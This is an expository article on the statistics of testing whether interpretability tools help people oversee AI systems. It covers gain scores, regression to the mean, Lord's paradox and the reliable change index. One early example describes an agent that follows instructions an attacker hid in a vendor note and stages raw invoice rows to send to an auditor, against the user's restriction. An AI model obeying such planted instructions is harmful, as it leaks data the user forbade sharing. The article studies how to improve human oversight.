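# Measuring whether interpretability tools improve human oversight decisions: statistical pitfalls and study designs

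## What it means for a tool to improve an overseer's decisions

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system's operation and output and intervening when a risk calls for it. For example, a radiologist checks a program's reading of a head scan, or a user approves an email before it is sent by an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own with tools such as a mailbox or a web browser. On this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe.

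The overseer usually sees what the system produced and little of how it got there. Researchers build interpretability tools to show more of that process, such as highlighted regions on an image, written explanations, summaries of an agent's steps, and viewers for a model's inner workings. But Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, cite a large body of work in which explanations often failed to improve people's comprehension or decisions.

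According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU's AI Act nonetheless requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to interpret its output correctly, with the help of any available interpretation tools, and to disregard, override or reverse it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without thinking. *Article 14* applies from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

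An *oversight decision* is a person's judgement whether to accept, reject, correct or report what an AI system produced or did. The person must actually exercise judgement. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on the roles people can have in automated decisions, does not count someone as an overseer if they must click "approve" every time and do so mechanically. With agents, the overseer is often also the user. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), this user has to pursue a goal with the system while granting it permissions, checking its accuracy and foreseeing its side effects. An *interpretability tool* is anything that shows a person why or how a model produced its output, from a sentence of explanation to a view of the model's internal features.

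Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give a good case. A user has an agent check a batch of supplier invoices and tells it that the outside auditor may receive nothing but the summary totals. Along the way the agent reads a vendor's note in which an attacker has hidden instructions, and it copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. Then it asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. A reviewer who sees only this request finds a permitted tool, an approved recipient and a dull file name, and will probably say yes. The researchers' interface, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, adds the user's original restriction, the history of the file, and a statement that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows. It leaves the verdict to the reviewer. The right answer is to refuse, and the question is whether reviewers give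 the right answer more often with the explanation than without it. (The ledger opens up nothing inside the model, but it does show how the agent arrived at its request, which is enough for the definition.)

### Four things that studies measure

Researchers have measured the benefit of such tools in very different ways. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveyed more than 100 papers on people who make decisions with AI help and found no common framework. The tasks ranged from predicting whether a defendant would reoffend to counting jellybeans. Four outcomes recur, and a tool can improve one of them while leaving the others unchanged or making them worse.

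Some studies measure how much people like or trust a tool. In *Who Should I Trust* (2023), a study of when people should follow an AI's advice, participants rated their trust, confidence and satisfaction on seven-point scales. Such ratings are easy to collect and may well predict whether people will want to use a tool, but they are a poor guide to whether it works. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested five kinds of explanation on 32 trained undergraduates and found no sign that the students' ratings predicted how much an explanation helped them. Trust can also be misplaced. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), an experiment in which 248 people worked with agents that plan before they act, plans that only looked plausible misled users about how far to trust the agent. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants who accepted an agent's wrong answer as correct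 had an average confidence of 3.6 out of 7 with the ordinary display and 4.8 with a new one designed to help them find errors.

Other studies measure whether people can predict the model's output, a task that researchers call forward simulation. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), each participant used an explanation to predict the AI's decision on 20 test trials, with the decision itself hidden. An overseer can already see the output and has to judge whether it is right. Somebody could predict that the agent will ask to send report.csv and still not see why it shouldn't. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* reasonably defends prediction as a minimal requirement of understanding, but concedes that success at it need not carry over to how well the person and AI perform together.

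Agreement with the AI is the share of cases in which the person's final decision matches the AI's recommendation, whether that recommendation is right or wrong. It can be lower in a group that makes better decisions, as in the data of Hossain and colleagues, where approving a request amounts to agreeing with the agent. Half of the requests broke the user's rules. Reviewers with the ledger approved 132 of 240 requests (55%) and decided 80.8% of their cases correctly, while reviewers with a conventional prompt approved 176 of 240 (73%) and decided 68.3% correctly.

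The remaining outcome is correct decisions, measured as the share of cases in which the person's judgement matches the truth. Scoring them requires knowing the truth about every case, which is one reason studies so often measure something else. But correct decisions are the outcome at issue, because oversight exists to prevent harm, and harm depends on which outputs the reviewer lets through. A reviewer who trusts the tool and understands the agent but still lets the forbidden file go out has not prevented any harm. The other outcomes are useful as possible causes of good decisions or explanations of bad ones, but they can mislead when they stand in for correct decisions, as the title of *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) warns. A study can measure several outcomes if it keeps them separate. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*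 (2018), for example, separately measured whether people in its apartment-price experiment could predict the model's estimate, how closely they followed it, and whether they corrected it on unusual apartments where the model erred.

An overseer can err by letting a bad output through or by blocking a good one. The *error-catching rate* is the share of the AI's wrong outputs on which the overseer still made the right decision. A reviewer could raise it to 100% by refusing everything, so Hossain and colleagues report approvals of harmless requests alongside approvals of violations. In a small experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, overall accuracy was 72.9% with the ordinary display and 77.1% with the new one. Their published averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers under each display, and that the whole difference came from two correct answers that people rejected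 under the ordinary display.

### Three basic designs

Finding out whether a tool improves decisions requires comparing decisions made with it to decisions made without it. But a person who has already judged a case can't judge it again as if it were new. Researchers have three basic ways around this problem.

Researchers can assign a separate group of people to each condition. Hossain and colleagues assigned 80 volunteers to four interfaces, 20 to each, and every volunteer decided on six harmless and six violating requests. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, divided 113 people among three permission systems and gave them all the same simulated day of 18 agent actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. People who had written standing rules in advance blocked 20.1 percentage points less of this overreach than people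 who were asked to approve each action. Most of the rules were "ask me", and people had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through in that group. With separate groups, nothing a person learns in one condition can affect their decisions in another. Random assignment also makes the groups alike on average, but any two groups may still differ, and with only 20 people in each, one may have better judges by chance. The researcher also can't see whether any individual improved, because each person worked under only one condition.

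Alternatively, the same people can work under both conditions. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 12 employees of a technology firm judge four of an agent's answers with the ordinary display and four with the new one. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. The researchers balanced the order of the displays, and which answers went with which display, across participants, so that neither practice nor an easier set of answers would favour one display. A person's score with the tool minus their score without it is a *gain score*, also called a difference or change score. Subtracting the scores removes differences in people's general ability from the comparison. However, this design requires two sets of cases of similar difficulty, and it assumes that what people learn from the tool does not affect their later work without it.

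In a before-and-after study, everyone starts without the tool. Hase and Bansal first showed their students 16 examples of a model's predictions without explanations and tested how well they could predict the model on new inputs. The students then reviewed the same 16 examples with explanations and retook the test on the same inputs. For LIME, a method that approximates a model near one input by a simple formula, accuracy on a table of income data rose by 11.3 points from an average starting level of 70.7%, with a margin of error of about 8.8 points. This was accuracy at predicting the model, so even a solid gain would not be a gain in oversight. Other things also changed between the two tests. By the second test, the students had seen the examples twice and the test questions once. All ten groups received some kind of explanation, so the study can't show how much a second round alone would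 have helped.

### The estimand, the true score and the error

Before choosing among these designs, a researcher should define the study's *estimand*. Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart (2021), in *What Is Your Estimand?*, use this term for the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, defined without reference to any statistical model. The same data can give very different answers for different estimands. Hossain and colleagues found that reviewers approved 55.0% of violating requests with the conventional prompt and 24.2% with the ledger. This difference estimates the effect of replacing a bare prompt with a full package of information. Another group saw exactly the facts in the ledger, listed in chronological order, and approved 32.5%. Comparing the ledger with this list isolates the effect of arranging the facts, and the researchers chose to emphasise this comparison. After statistical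 adjustment, the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The evidence that information helped is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the arrangement did.

The natural estimand for an interpretability tool is the causal effect that giving people the explanation has on the quality of their decisions, which *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) calls *behavioural value*. Researchers usually mean the average of this effect over some population of overseers and cases. The benefit to a particular overseer and the proportion of overseers who benefit at all are different estimands. A study can estimate the average well enough and still provide no useful estimate of how much an individual overseer benefits.

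The reason is measurement error. Psychometrics, the statistics of mental testing, starts from a simple equation:

observed score = true score + error

A person's *true score* is the average they would get over many repetitions of the same measurement if earlier repetitions didn't affect later ones. The error is the difference between an observed score and that average, due to things such as a lucky guess, a lapse of attention, or a set of cases that happened to suit the person. The error averages to zero, and the standard theory assumes that it is unrelated to the person's ability. The variance of the observed scores in a group (the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread) is therefore the variance of the true scores plus the variance of the errors.

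*Reliability* is the share of the observed variance that comes from real differences between people:

reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores

A reliability of 1 means that every difference between people's scores is real, and a reliability of 0 means that the differences are all noise. Reliability depends on who is tested, so the same test can be reliable in one group and unreliable in another. A test of 20 cases will separate a mixture of novices and experts by skill fairly well, but if equally skilled reviewers take it, nearly all of the variation in their scores will be error, even though the test is just as precise. Gain scores, which are differences between two scores, have their own reliability, and it can be very different from that of the original scores.

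### An example to calculate with

Suppose that every overseer in a study judges 20 cases without a tool and 20 comparable cases with it.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Cases per person in each condition | 20 |
| Typical share of correct decisions | about 70% |
| Standard deviation of true ability between people | 8 points |
| Average true effect of the tool | 5 points |
| Standard deviation of the true effect between people | 5 points |

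The numbers are invented, but the accuracy is close to that in published experiments on agents, and in many of those each person sees fewer than 20 cases. If abilities follow a bell curve, about two thirds of the overseers have a true score between 62% and 78%. The tool helps most of them, but if its effects also follow a bell curve, about one overseer in six decides slightly worse with it than without it.

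Now take one overseer whose true score is exactly 70%, and treat each case as an independent draw with a 70% chance of a correct decision. On average this person gets 14 of the 20 cases right. The standard deviation of the number right is √(20 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 2 cases. As a share of 20 cases that is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 20) ≈ 0.102

or about 10 percentage points. This is the *standard error* of the person's score, the typical distance between the score and the truth about that person. More than one time in five, this overseer will score below 60% or above 80% with no change in ability whatsoever. The error in a single score is thus about twice the average effect that the study is looking for.

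Psychometricians have argued for decades over whether the difference between two noisy scores can measure anything useful. Researchers who evaluate AI disagree about what an adequate study needs instead of, or in addition to, such a difference. Proposals include a randomised trial on real oversight work, with the rigour set out in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026); a comparison of the gain with the largest gain the available information allows; and the use of AI auditors in place of human overseers. Much of the disagreement concerns scores already near their ceiling, opposite effects that cancel out in an average, and studies with too few people or cases.

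## The case against gain scores

Cronbach and Furby made the best-known attack on gain scores in *How We Should Measure "Change": Or Should We?* (1970). They argued that gain scores are rarely useful, however one adjusts or refines them, and that researchers who ask about gains would usually do better to ask a different question. They meant this to cover any difference between two scores, not only changes over time, so it also applies to overseers' gain scores.

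The critics built on the work of Frederic Lord, a psychometrician at the Educational Testing Service. In *The Measurement of Growth*, Lord (1956) used a worked example to show that subtracting a student's first score from the second estimates their true gain poorly, and he derived a better estimate from both scores. The critics' statistical argument is that the difference between two noisy scores is mostly noise, and that this noise makes people who did badly the first time look like the ones who improved.

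### Subtraction keeps both errors

Write an overseer's score without the tool as T₁ + E₁, the true score plus the error, and the score with the tool as T₂ + E₂. Then

gain = (T₂ − T₁) + (E₂ − E₁)

Subtraction removes the general ability that T₁ and T₂ share, so the only true differences between people that remain are in how much the tool helped them. The errors don't cancel, because they are independent, and a lucky guess without the tool doesn't change the chance of a lucky guess with it. The variances of independent errors add even when one error is subtracted from the other, so a gain has about twice the error variance of a single score, and usually much less true variance.

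Suppose that both scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and a reliability of 0.80, and that the correlation between them is 0.70. Each score then has a variance of 100, of which 80 is true and 20 is error. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance, which here is 100 + 100 − 2 × 70 = 60. The two errors account for 40 of that 60. Only 20 is left for real differences in gain, so the reliability of the gain is 20/60, or 0.33. Textbooks put the same calculation into one line, where r is the reliability of each score and c is their correlation:

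reliability of the gain = (r − c) / (1 − c) = (0.80 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) ≈ 0.33

Two reliable tests have produced a difference that is two-thirds noise. The proportion of noise grows as the correlation between the tests rises. With r fixed at 0.80, the reliability of the gain is 0.67 when c is 0.40, 0.50 when c is 0.60, and zero when c reaches 0.80. This is a problem for before-and-after comparisons because both tests should measure the same thing, and such tests tend to correlate highly. According to Williams and Zimmerman (1996), in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?*, most authors who called gain scores unreliable relied on this formula or a close variant. Defenders of gain scores emphasize that the formula is a special case of a general one that lets the two scores differ in spread and reliability.

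For the imaginary overseers introduced earlier, who judge 20 cases in each condition, we can calculate the reliability of the gain directly from the definition. The true effect of the tool varies between people with a standard deviation of 5 points, so its variance is 25. The error in each score has a standard deviation of about 10 points, so its variance is about 100. The reliability of the gain is therefore 25 / (25 + 100 + 100), or about 0.11. An overseer who goes from 60% without the tool to 80% with it has a raw gain of 20 points. But if the tool's effect is unrelated to ability, a regression estimate of the kind Lord proposed puts this person's true gain at about 6 points, barely more than the average of 5.

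Lord (1958), in *The Utilization of Unreliable Difference Scores*, calculated how often judgements about individual students would be correct at each level of reliability, and concluded that a difference score can be quite useful even when its reliability is very low. For example, if gain scores have a reliability of 0.11 and the distributions are normal, an overseer's observed gain will correctly show whether the tool actually helps that overseer more than average about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That may be accurate enough for choosing whom to interview about the tool, but it is a poor basis for deciding who gets to use it.

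### Why the weakest overseers seem to gain most

Researchers can't count on averaging out this noise, because it isn't spread evenly. Cronbach and Furby's main complaint was that raw gains are "systematically related to any random error of measurement". The error E₁ is added to the baseline score and subtracted from the gain, so an overseer who loses 10 points to bad luck on the first test will have a baseline 10 points too low and a gain 10 points too high.

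Statisticians call this *mathematical coupling*. Clifton and Clifton (2019), in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, conclude from their derivation that change and baseline are always correlated, usually negatively. The correlation can be strong even when no one has really changed. If both scores were pure noise with the same spread, the correlation between baseline and gain would be −0.71.

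For the people tested, the same phenomenon appears as *regression to the mean*, in which those who do unusually badly on one test will, on average, do less badly on the next. *Limitations of the pre-post design*, a textbook chapter on evaluating treatments, explains it with dice. If ten people each throw a die ten times and add up the results, the five with the lowest totals will probably improve when they throw again, and the five with the highest will probably decline. Real tests mix skill with luck, so people move only part of the way back to the mean. The chapter also gives a simulation in which no child's ability improves. Among children who first scored more than one standard deviation below average, the average second score was 1.27 standard deviations below the mean when the test's reliability was 0.8, but only 0.16 below when it was 0.2. A researcher could therefore make a useless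 treatment look good by picking poor performers on an unreliable test.

In the example with 20 cases, about 39% of the variance in baseline scores (64 of 164) comes from real differences in ability. So an overseer who scores 10 points below average is, on average, only about 4 points below average in true ability. Suppose again that the tool's true effect averages 5 points at every level of ability.

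| Score without the tool | Average true ability of people with this score | Average score with the tool | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 66% | 71% | +11 |
| 70% | 70% | 75% | +5 |
| 80% | 74% | 79% | −1 |

A researcher who sorted these overseers by baseline score would report that the tool greatly helps weak reviewers and slightly harms strong ones, and both findings would be false. There is therefore reason to doubt a claim that a tool helps novices most if the researcher used the same baseline scores to pick the novices and to calculate their gains.

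*Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* describes how medical researchers made this mistake in many trials of blood-pressure drugs. Pressure fell most in patients who started with the highest readings, so the researchers concluded that the drugs were more potent in those patients. The pattern disappeared when statisticians analysed the data with a more suitable method.

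Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, which analysed how 140 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predicted probabilities. The AI gave no explanations, so it was not an interpretability tool, but the same arithmetic applies. The researchers measured the error in each reading as the distance between the radiologist's probability and an expert panel's, on a scale from 0 to 100. When they used all the cases to calculate both baseline error and benefit, each extra point of baseline error was associated with about 0.31 points more benefit, a highly significant result. The most accurate group of radiologists seemed to get worse by 1.1 points with AI.

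Yu and colleagues then used split sampling, calculating each radiologist's baseline from one set of cases and the benefit from other cases, so that a lucky reading could no longer affect both numbers. The relationship was still positive but no longer statistically significant, and the apparent harm to the most accurate group shrank to about 0.3 points, with an interval that included zero. Weaker radiologists may still benefit somewhat more than stronger ones, but most of the evidence for this had come from the same chance errors affecting both the baseline and the benefit.

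Another way out is to define the groups by something other than a test score. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment that compared people with less and more education. Without an AI assistant, 49.5% of the less educated participants and 64.7% of the more educated ones found the root cause of the problem in their task. With the assistant, 84.1% and 88.1% did. The benefit was 11.2 percentage points larger for the less educated group, and regression to the mean can't explain that, because nobody landed in this group by having a bad day on the test. (With both groups so near the top of the scale, a ceiling might explain part of it.)

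A control group also solves the problem. If low scorers who never receive the tool improve by 6 points on a second test, the researcher can subtract those 6 points from the improvement of low scorers who do receive it.

### Lord's paradox

Control groups work because random assignment makes the groups alike on average. But teams often decide for themselves whether to adopt a tool, so the groups may differ from the start. Lord showed in 1967 that two reasonable ways to adjust for such a difference can give contradictory answers. In his example, a university wants to know how its dining-hall food affects male and female students' weight. One statistician subtracts September weights from June weights and finds no average change in either sex. Another compares men and women who started at the same weight and finds that the men gained more.

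In a version with overseers, department A works without a tool throughout, and department B adopts one between two tests. Within each department, people who score 10 points apart on the first test score an average of 5 points apart on the second because of regression to the mean.

| | Department A (no tool) | Department B (tool) |
|---|---|---|
| Average on the first test | 60% | 80% |
| Average on the second test | 60% | 80% |
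| Average gain | 0 | 0 |
| Expected second score of someone who first scored 70% | 65% | 75% |

Subtracting the baseline gives an effect of zero, while adjusting for it with analysis of covariance gives an effect of 10 points. Both methods start with the 20-point difference on the second test. Subtraction then removes the full 20-point difference on the first test, while adjustment removes only half of it, because half of a difference between two colleagues usually persists.

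Which answer is right depends on why the departments differed on the first test. If department B hires better reviewers, it would have scored 80% again without the tool, so the tool had no effect. But if a manager gave the tool to people who happened to do well on the first test, their scores would have fallen back to about 70% without it, so the tool added 10 points. The scores are the same under both explanations, so analyzing them alone can't show which is right. Lord concluded that "there simply is no logical or statistical procedure" that can reliably correct for such initial differences between groups, and Cronbach and Furby quote him with approval.

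Later writers have been more willing to recommend one method over the other. *Change scores vs. ANCOVA* (2012) recommends subtraction when the initial differences are real, as they are if department B hires better people. Tennant, Tomova and colleagues (2023), in *Lord's 'paradox' explained*, prefer adjustment in most studies without random assignment, though they warn that error in the baseline biases it too. They simulated Lord's example with a true effect of 6.0 kg on the final weight of people who started at the same weight. Subtraction gave 0.0 kg. Adjustment gave 6.0 kg when the starting weight was free of error, 7.8 kg when it came from a single noisy weighing, and 7.0 kg when it was the average of two weighings. But subtraction is wrong here only because their estimand was the effect at a fixed starting weight. If the question were whether the gap between the two groups had grown,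 0.0 kg would be correct.

Random assignment removes the paradox. The groups start out equal on average, so both methods estimate the same effect, and the choice between them depends on their precision. According to Dimitrov and Rumrill (2003), in *Pretest-posttest designs and measurement of change*, adjustment is usually more likely to detect a real effect.

### What Cronbach and Furby recommend instead

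Cronbach and Furby thought much of the confusion arose because people measured change for different purposes but expected one kind of score to serve them all. They distinguished four purposes and defended a gain score of any kind for only one, picking out individuals.

| Why someone measures change | An example from oversight | What Cronbach and Furby advise |
|---|---|---|
| To compare treatments | Does the tool lead to more correct decisions? | Compare the later scores, adjusted for the baseline |
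| To find out what kind of person gains most | Do experienced reviewers get more from the tool? | Predict the later score from baseline and experience together |
| To pick out individuals for special attention | Which reviewers got surprisingly little from the tool? | Use residual gain, not raw gain |
| To measure a psychological trait | How good is each reviewer at using explanations? | Keep the two scores separate and let the data determine their weights |

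They saw "no virtue" in using change as the outcome of an experiment. If the tool was assigned at random, comparing the groups' later scores is enough to estimate its effect, and the baseline makes that estimate more precise. When the benefit depends on where people started, they wanted researchers to report how the later score varies with the baseline in each group, and regarded a single average effect as uninterpretable. When groups were not formed at random, they thought researchers could usefully describe each group but could not compare the effects of the treatments.

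They accepted subtracting one group average from another. In a study with a single group, they wrote, the difference between the group's averages before and after treatment is the best available estimate of the average true change. But that difference doesn't show whether the treatment caused the change. *Limitations of the pre-post design* describes a study in which two groups of children practised understanding sentences with a computer game. Both groups did substantially better on a language test afterwards, but so did a third group that had only ordinary lessons.

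The question of who gains most also goes back to Lord. In *Elementary Models for Measuring Change* (1962), he argued that anyone looking for the causes of weight gain should hold initial weight constant, since otherwise they may find factors that are related only to initial weight. Similarly, a study of whether experience makes a tool more useful should compare experienced and inexperienced reviewers who had the same baseline, ideally the same true baseline, because reviewers with equal observed scores can differ in ability.

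Cronbach and Furby were also sceptical that two scores on the same task measure the same thing. In studies of physical coordination, intelligence had predicted people's scores in early trials but not in later ones. Psychologists took this to mean that intelligence stops mattering, but Cronbach and Furby suggested that bright people work out the task early and have nothing left to gain from thinking about it, while slower people are still catching up. Likewise, an overseer's score without a tool may depend mostly on knowledge of the subject, while their score with the tool may depend partly on skill at reading its display. Subtracting one score from the other gives them equal and opposite weight, and Cronbach and Furby saw little reason to expect the difference to measure any particular ability.

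They did allow one measure, *residual gain*, which is the difference between a person's later score and the score predicted from their baseline. In the example with 20 cases, people who score 60% without the tool average 71% with it, and people who score 80% average 79%. Suppose one reviewer goes from 60% to 75% and another from 80% to 85%. Their raw gains are 15 and 5 points, but their residual gains are 4 and 6 points, so the order is reversed. Residual gain is uncorrelated with the observed baseline, so low scorers no longer show larger gains on average. Bad luck on the first test still raises a person's residual gain, because it lowers the prediction, but by less than it raises their raw gain. In this example, 10 points of bad luck add 10 points to the raw gain and about 4 to the residual gain.

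Residual gain is not a corrected version of the raw gain, because if a tool helps weak reviewers most, the prediction will include that extra help and the residual will leave it out. Cronbach and Furby recommended residual gain only for finding people who changed more or less than expected, and they wanted the prediction to use everything known about the person beforehand, not just one test. They warned that even then it is very hard to rule out chance as the cause of an unexpected gain. The scores in the example typically differ from their predictions by about 13 points, mostly by chance, so neither of these two reviewers stands out.

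## The defence of gain scores

Williams and Zimmerman argued in 1996 that critics of gain scores had based their examples on the least favourable assumptions. They noted that hardly anyone had measured how reliable real gains were. The textbook formula for this reliability assumes that both tests have the same spread and the same reliability, but a treatment that works will often change the spread.

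### When the spread of scores changes

The general formula drops both assumptions. Let r₁ and r₂ be the reliabilities of the first and second scores, c the correlation between the scores, and λ the standard deviation of the first score divided by that of the second. Then

reliability of the gain = (λr₁ + r₂/λ − 2c) / (λ + 1/λ − 2c)

The numerator is the variance of the true gains and the denominator is the variance of the observed gains, each divided by the product of the two standard deviations. Suppose r₁ is 0.80, r₂ is 0.90 and c is 0.70.

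| SD of first score | SD of second score | λ | Variance of observed gains | Variance of true gains | Reliability of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 60 | 30 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 220 | 160 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 10 | 2 | 220 | 130 | 0.59 |

If everyone gained the same amount, the spread of true scores would not change. When the spread doubles, some people must have gained much more than others, and a gain score can detect differences that large. Williams and Zimmerman cite a proof that, for two equally reliable tests, the reliability of the gain is lowest when λ is exactly 1, the value the textbooks assume. Researchers can also impose this value by accident if they standardize each set of scores before subtracting.

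Teaching experiments often produce a λ below 1. Most students start out knowing little of the subject, so their first scores bunch together near the bottom, and the lessons then spread them out. An interpretability tool might do the same on a task that no one can manage unaided, if people who read the display carefully improve while everyone else keeps guessing. A ceiling instead bunches the second scores together and pushes λ above 1.

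The textbooks also tend to hold the correlation between the tests fixed while varying the tests' reliability. Williams and Zimmerman object that the correlation changes with reliability, because noise in the scores weakens it. It makes more sense to fix the correlation between the true scores. If that correlation is 0.20 and the two tests have equal spreads, raising the reliability of both tests from 0.30 to 0.75 raises the reliability of the gain from about 0.25 to 0.70. This example is generous for a study of overseers, though. In the running example of 20 cases per condition, true scores with and without the tool correlate at about 0.85, and the same improvement in the tests would raise the reliability of the gain only from 0.06 to 0.31.

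The errors on the two tests may also be correlated. A reviewer who slept badly may do worse on both, and subtraction then removes part of the error. If the errors in the running example correlated at 0.5, the error variance of a gain would fall from 200 to 100, and its reliability would rise from 0.11 to 0.20. But most of the error in that example comes from lucky guesses and from which cases a person happened to get, and there is little reason to expect such luck to carry over to a second set of cases.

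With the running example's λ of about 0.93, the general formula still gives a reliability of 0.11. The gains are unreliable because there are only 20 cases and the tool's benefit doesn't vary much between people. Williams and Zimmerman accept that many gain scores are unreliable. They deny only that statistical theory can determine in advance whether gain scores are reliable. They wrote that a function of two scores is "not unreliable just because that function is a difference".

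Gains in a real experiment can have a reliability well above 0.11. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (Mahjabin and Baten, 2026) had 400 people rate their own willingness to admit they might be wrong, before and after a conversation with a chatbot. Half of them talked about intellectual humility, and the rest about something unrelated. Gains had a standard deviation of 0.45 points in the first group and 0.34 in the second. If the variation in the control group was all error, and error was equally large in both groups, the reliability of the gain among treated participants was (0.45² − 0.34²) / 0.45², or about 0.43. A score based on 20 right-or-wrong decisions is much noisier than a questionnaire like this one, so gains in oversight studies will probably be less reliable.

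### Precise scores with no reliability

Collins (1996), in *Is reliability obsolete?*, asked whether the traditional idea of reliability is relevant to measuring change. In her example, everyone improves by exactly the same amount and the instrument measures this without error. Yet because people's true gains don't differ, the conventional formula, as she read it, gives these gains a reliability of zero.

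Williams and Zimmerman replied in *Commentary on the Commentaries of Collins and Humphreys*, where they corrected a detail and accepted the point. With no error, the formula divides zero by zero and reliability is undefined. Any error makes reliability exactly zero, even one so small that the measurement is nearly perfect. They added that this is not specific to gains, since an ordinary test also has a reliability of zero when everyone who takes it has the same true score. They concluded that test theory had never satisfactorily defined reliability, if people wanted it to mean precision.

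Mellenbergh (1999), in *A note on simple gain score precision*, distinguished the reliability of gain scores, which is a property of a population, from what he called information, which concerns an individual. If reliability is low, researchers should not correlate gains with other characteristics of the people in that population, and if information is low, they cannot say anything precise about one person's gain. Collins's example has low reliability but high information, because every individual's gain is known almost perfectly but correlating gains with anything would be pointless. In the running example both are low, since the standard error of one overseer's gain is about 14 points.

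### Why the average can still be clear

Neither problem prevents a researcher from finding out whether the tool helps on average. In *Unreliability of difference scores*, Overall and Woodward (1975) even argued that a test comparing treatment groups is most powerful when the difference scores have zero reliability.

Suppose that 100 overseers each judge 20 cases without the tool and 20 equally difficult cases with it. The variance of the observed gains is 25 + 100 + 100 = 225, where 25 comes from true differences in gain between overseers and each 100 comes from noise in one of the two scores. The standard deviation is therefore 15 points, and the average of 100 gains has a standard error of 15/√100 = 1.5 points. The tool's average effect of 5 points is about 3.3 standard errors from zero, which is strong evidence by ordinary standards, even though noise makes up almost nine-tenths of the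 variance in individual gains.

| SD of the tool's true benefit between people | Cases per condition | Reliability of individual gains | Average gain, in standard errors from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 20 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 5 points | 20 | 0.11 | 3.3 |
| 15 points | 20 | 0.53 | 2.4 |
| 5 points | 80 | 0.33 | 5.8 |

Real differences in benefit add scatter to the gains, just as measurement error does. They make the gains more reliable but the average less certain, which is how Overall and Woodward's paradox arises. Noise is still harmful, as the last row shows. Judging more cases reduces the error in each score, which makes the gains more reliable and strengthens the evidence about the average.

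Humphreys and Drasgow (1989), in *Some comments on the relation between reliability and statistical power*, objected that the statistical model behind the claim that reliability is unimportant rarely suits psychological data. The objection is fair when applied to the extreme case in which a tool helps every overseer by exactly the same amount, since hardly any tool will do that. But the argument still holds when the benefit varies somewhat, because raising its standard deviation from 0 to 5 points reduces power very little here. A low reliability coefficient is therefore not, by itself, a reason to reject a study's estimate of the average effect.

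Experimental psychologists later met the same problem. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of the ink in which a word is printed, and they find blue ink harder to name when the word is "red". *Reliability and statistical power* describes this effect as easy to demonstrate in fairly small samples. Yet when researchers measure the effect twice in the same people, the two results often agree poorly. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) named this pattern in *The reliability paradox*, which reports that tasks with robust effects often fail to measure individual differences reliably.

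Selection may be part of the explanation. According to *Test-retest reliability for common tasks in vision science*, tasks that became popular because they produced dependable group effects may have been the ones on which people differ least. The same could happen with interpretability tools, because a design team that keeps the displays with the clearest average benefit will tend to favour those that help everyone about equally. That is a good property in a tool, but it makes it harder to use the same experiment later to find out which overseers benefit most.

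Researchers can design tasks for that purpose instead. In *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks*, task changes that forced people to process the conflicting information produced reliable individual differences in under 100 trials per task. An oversight task might similarly concentrate on cases where using the explanation well makes a large difference to the verdict. Adding more cases also helps, although stable measures of a person may require testing in more than one session, according to *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks*.

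### Who benefits, and who should be certified

It is much easier to find out which kinds of people benefit from a tool than which particular people do. Suppose the tool's true benefit correlates at 0.5 with an overseer's years of experience. If the gain scores have a reliability of 0.11, the observed gains will correlate with experience at only about 0.17. A study of 100 people could easily miss that correlation, but a study of 1,000 would probably detect it. Researchers could then say that more experienced overseers tend to benefit more from the tool, but not whether any particular one does.

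For particular people, the usual method is the *reliable change index*. It divides a person's change by the standard error of a change:

index = (second score − first score) / standard error of the difference

The researcher calls a change a reliable improvement if the index is above 1.96 and a reliable decline if it is below −1.96. When no one has really changed, about 5% of people will still fall outside these cutoffs by chance.

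In the running example, the standard error of a change is about 14 points, so an overseer has to improve by about 28 points, or six more correct decisions out of 20, to count as reliably improved. Only 6 or 7 overseers in 100 would do so. An overseer whose true benefit from the tool is 15 points, three times the average, would have less than a one in five chance of reaching that threshold. The index requires strong evidence of change, so it misses most people who benefit.

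Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) applied the index to a performance measure in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*. Each of 968 people had three text conversations with a chatbot that played someone in trouble, for example after losing a job. Between conversations, some participants received feedback from an AI coach, some watched two short videos, some got both, and a control group got neither. A language model scored how well each participant expressed empathy. The researchers estimated the measurement error from how much the control group's scores fluctuated between conversations.

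| Group | Reliably improved | Reliably declined |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| Videos | 9.0% | 1.6% |
| AI coach | 21.6% | 0.4% |
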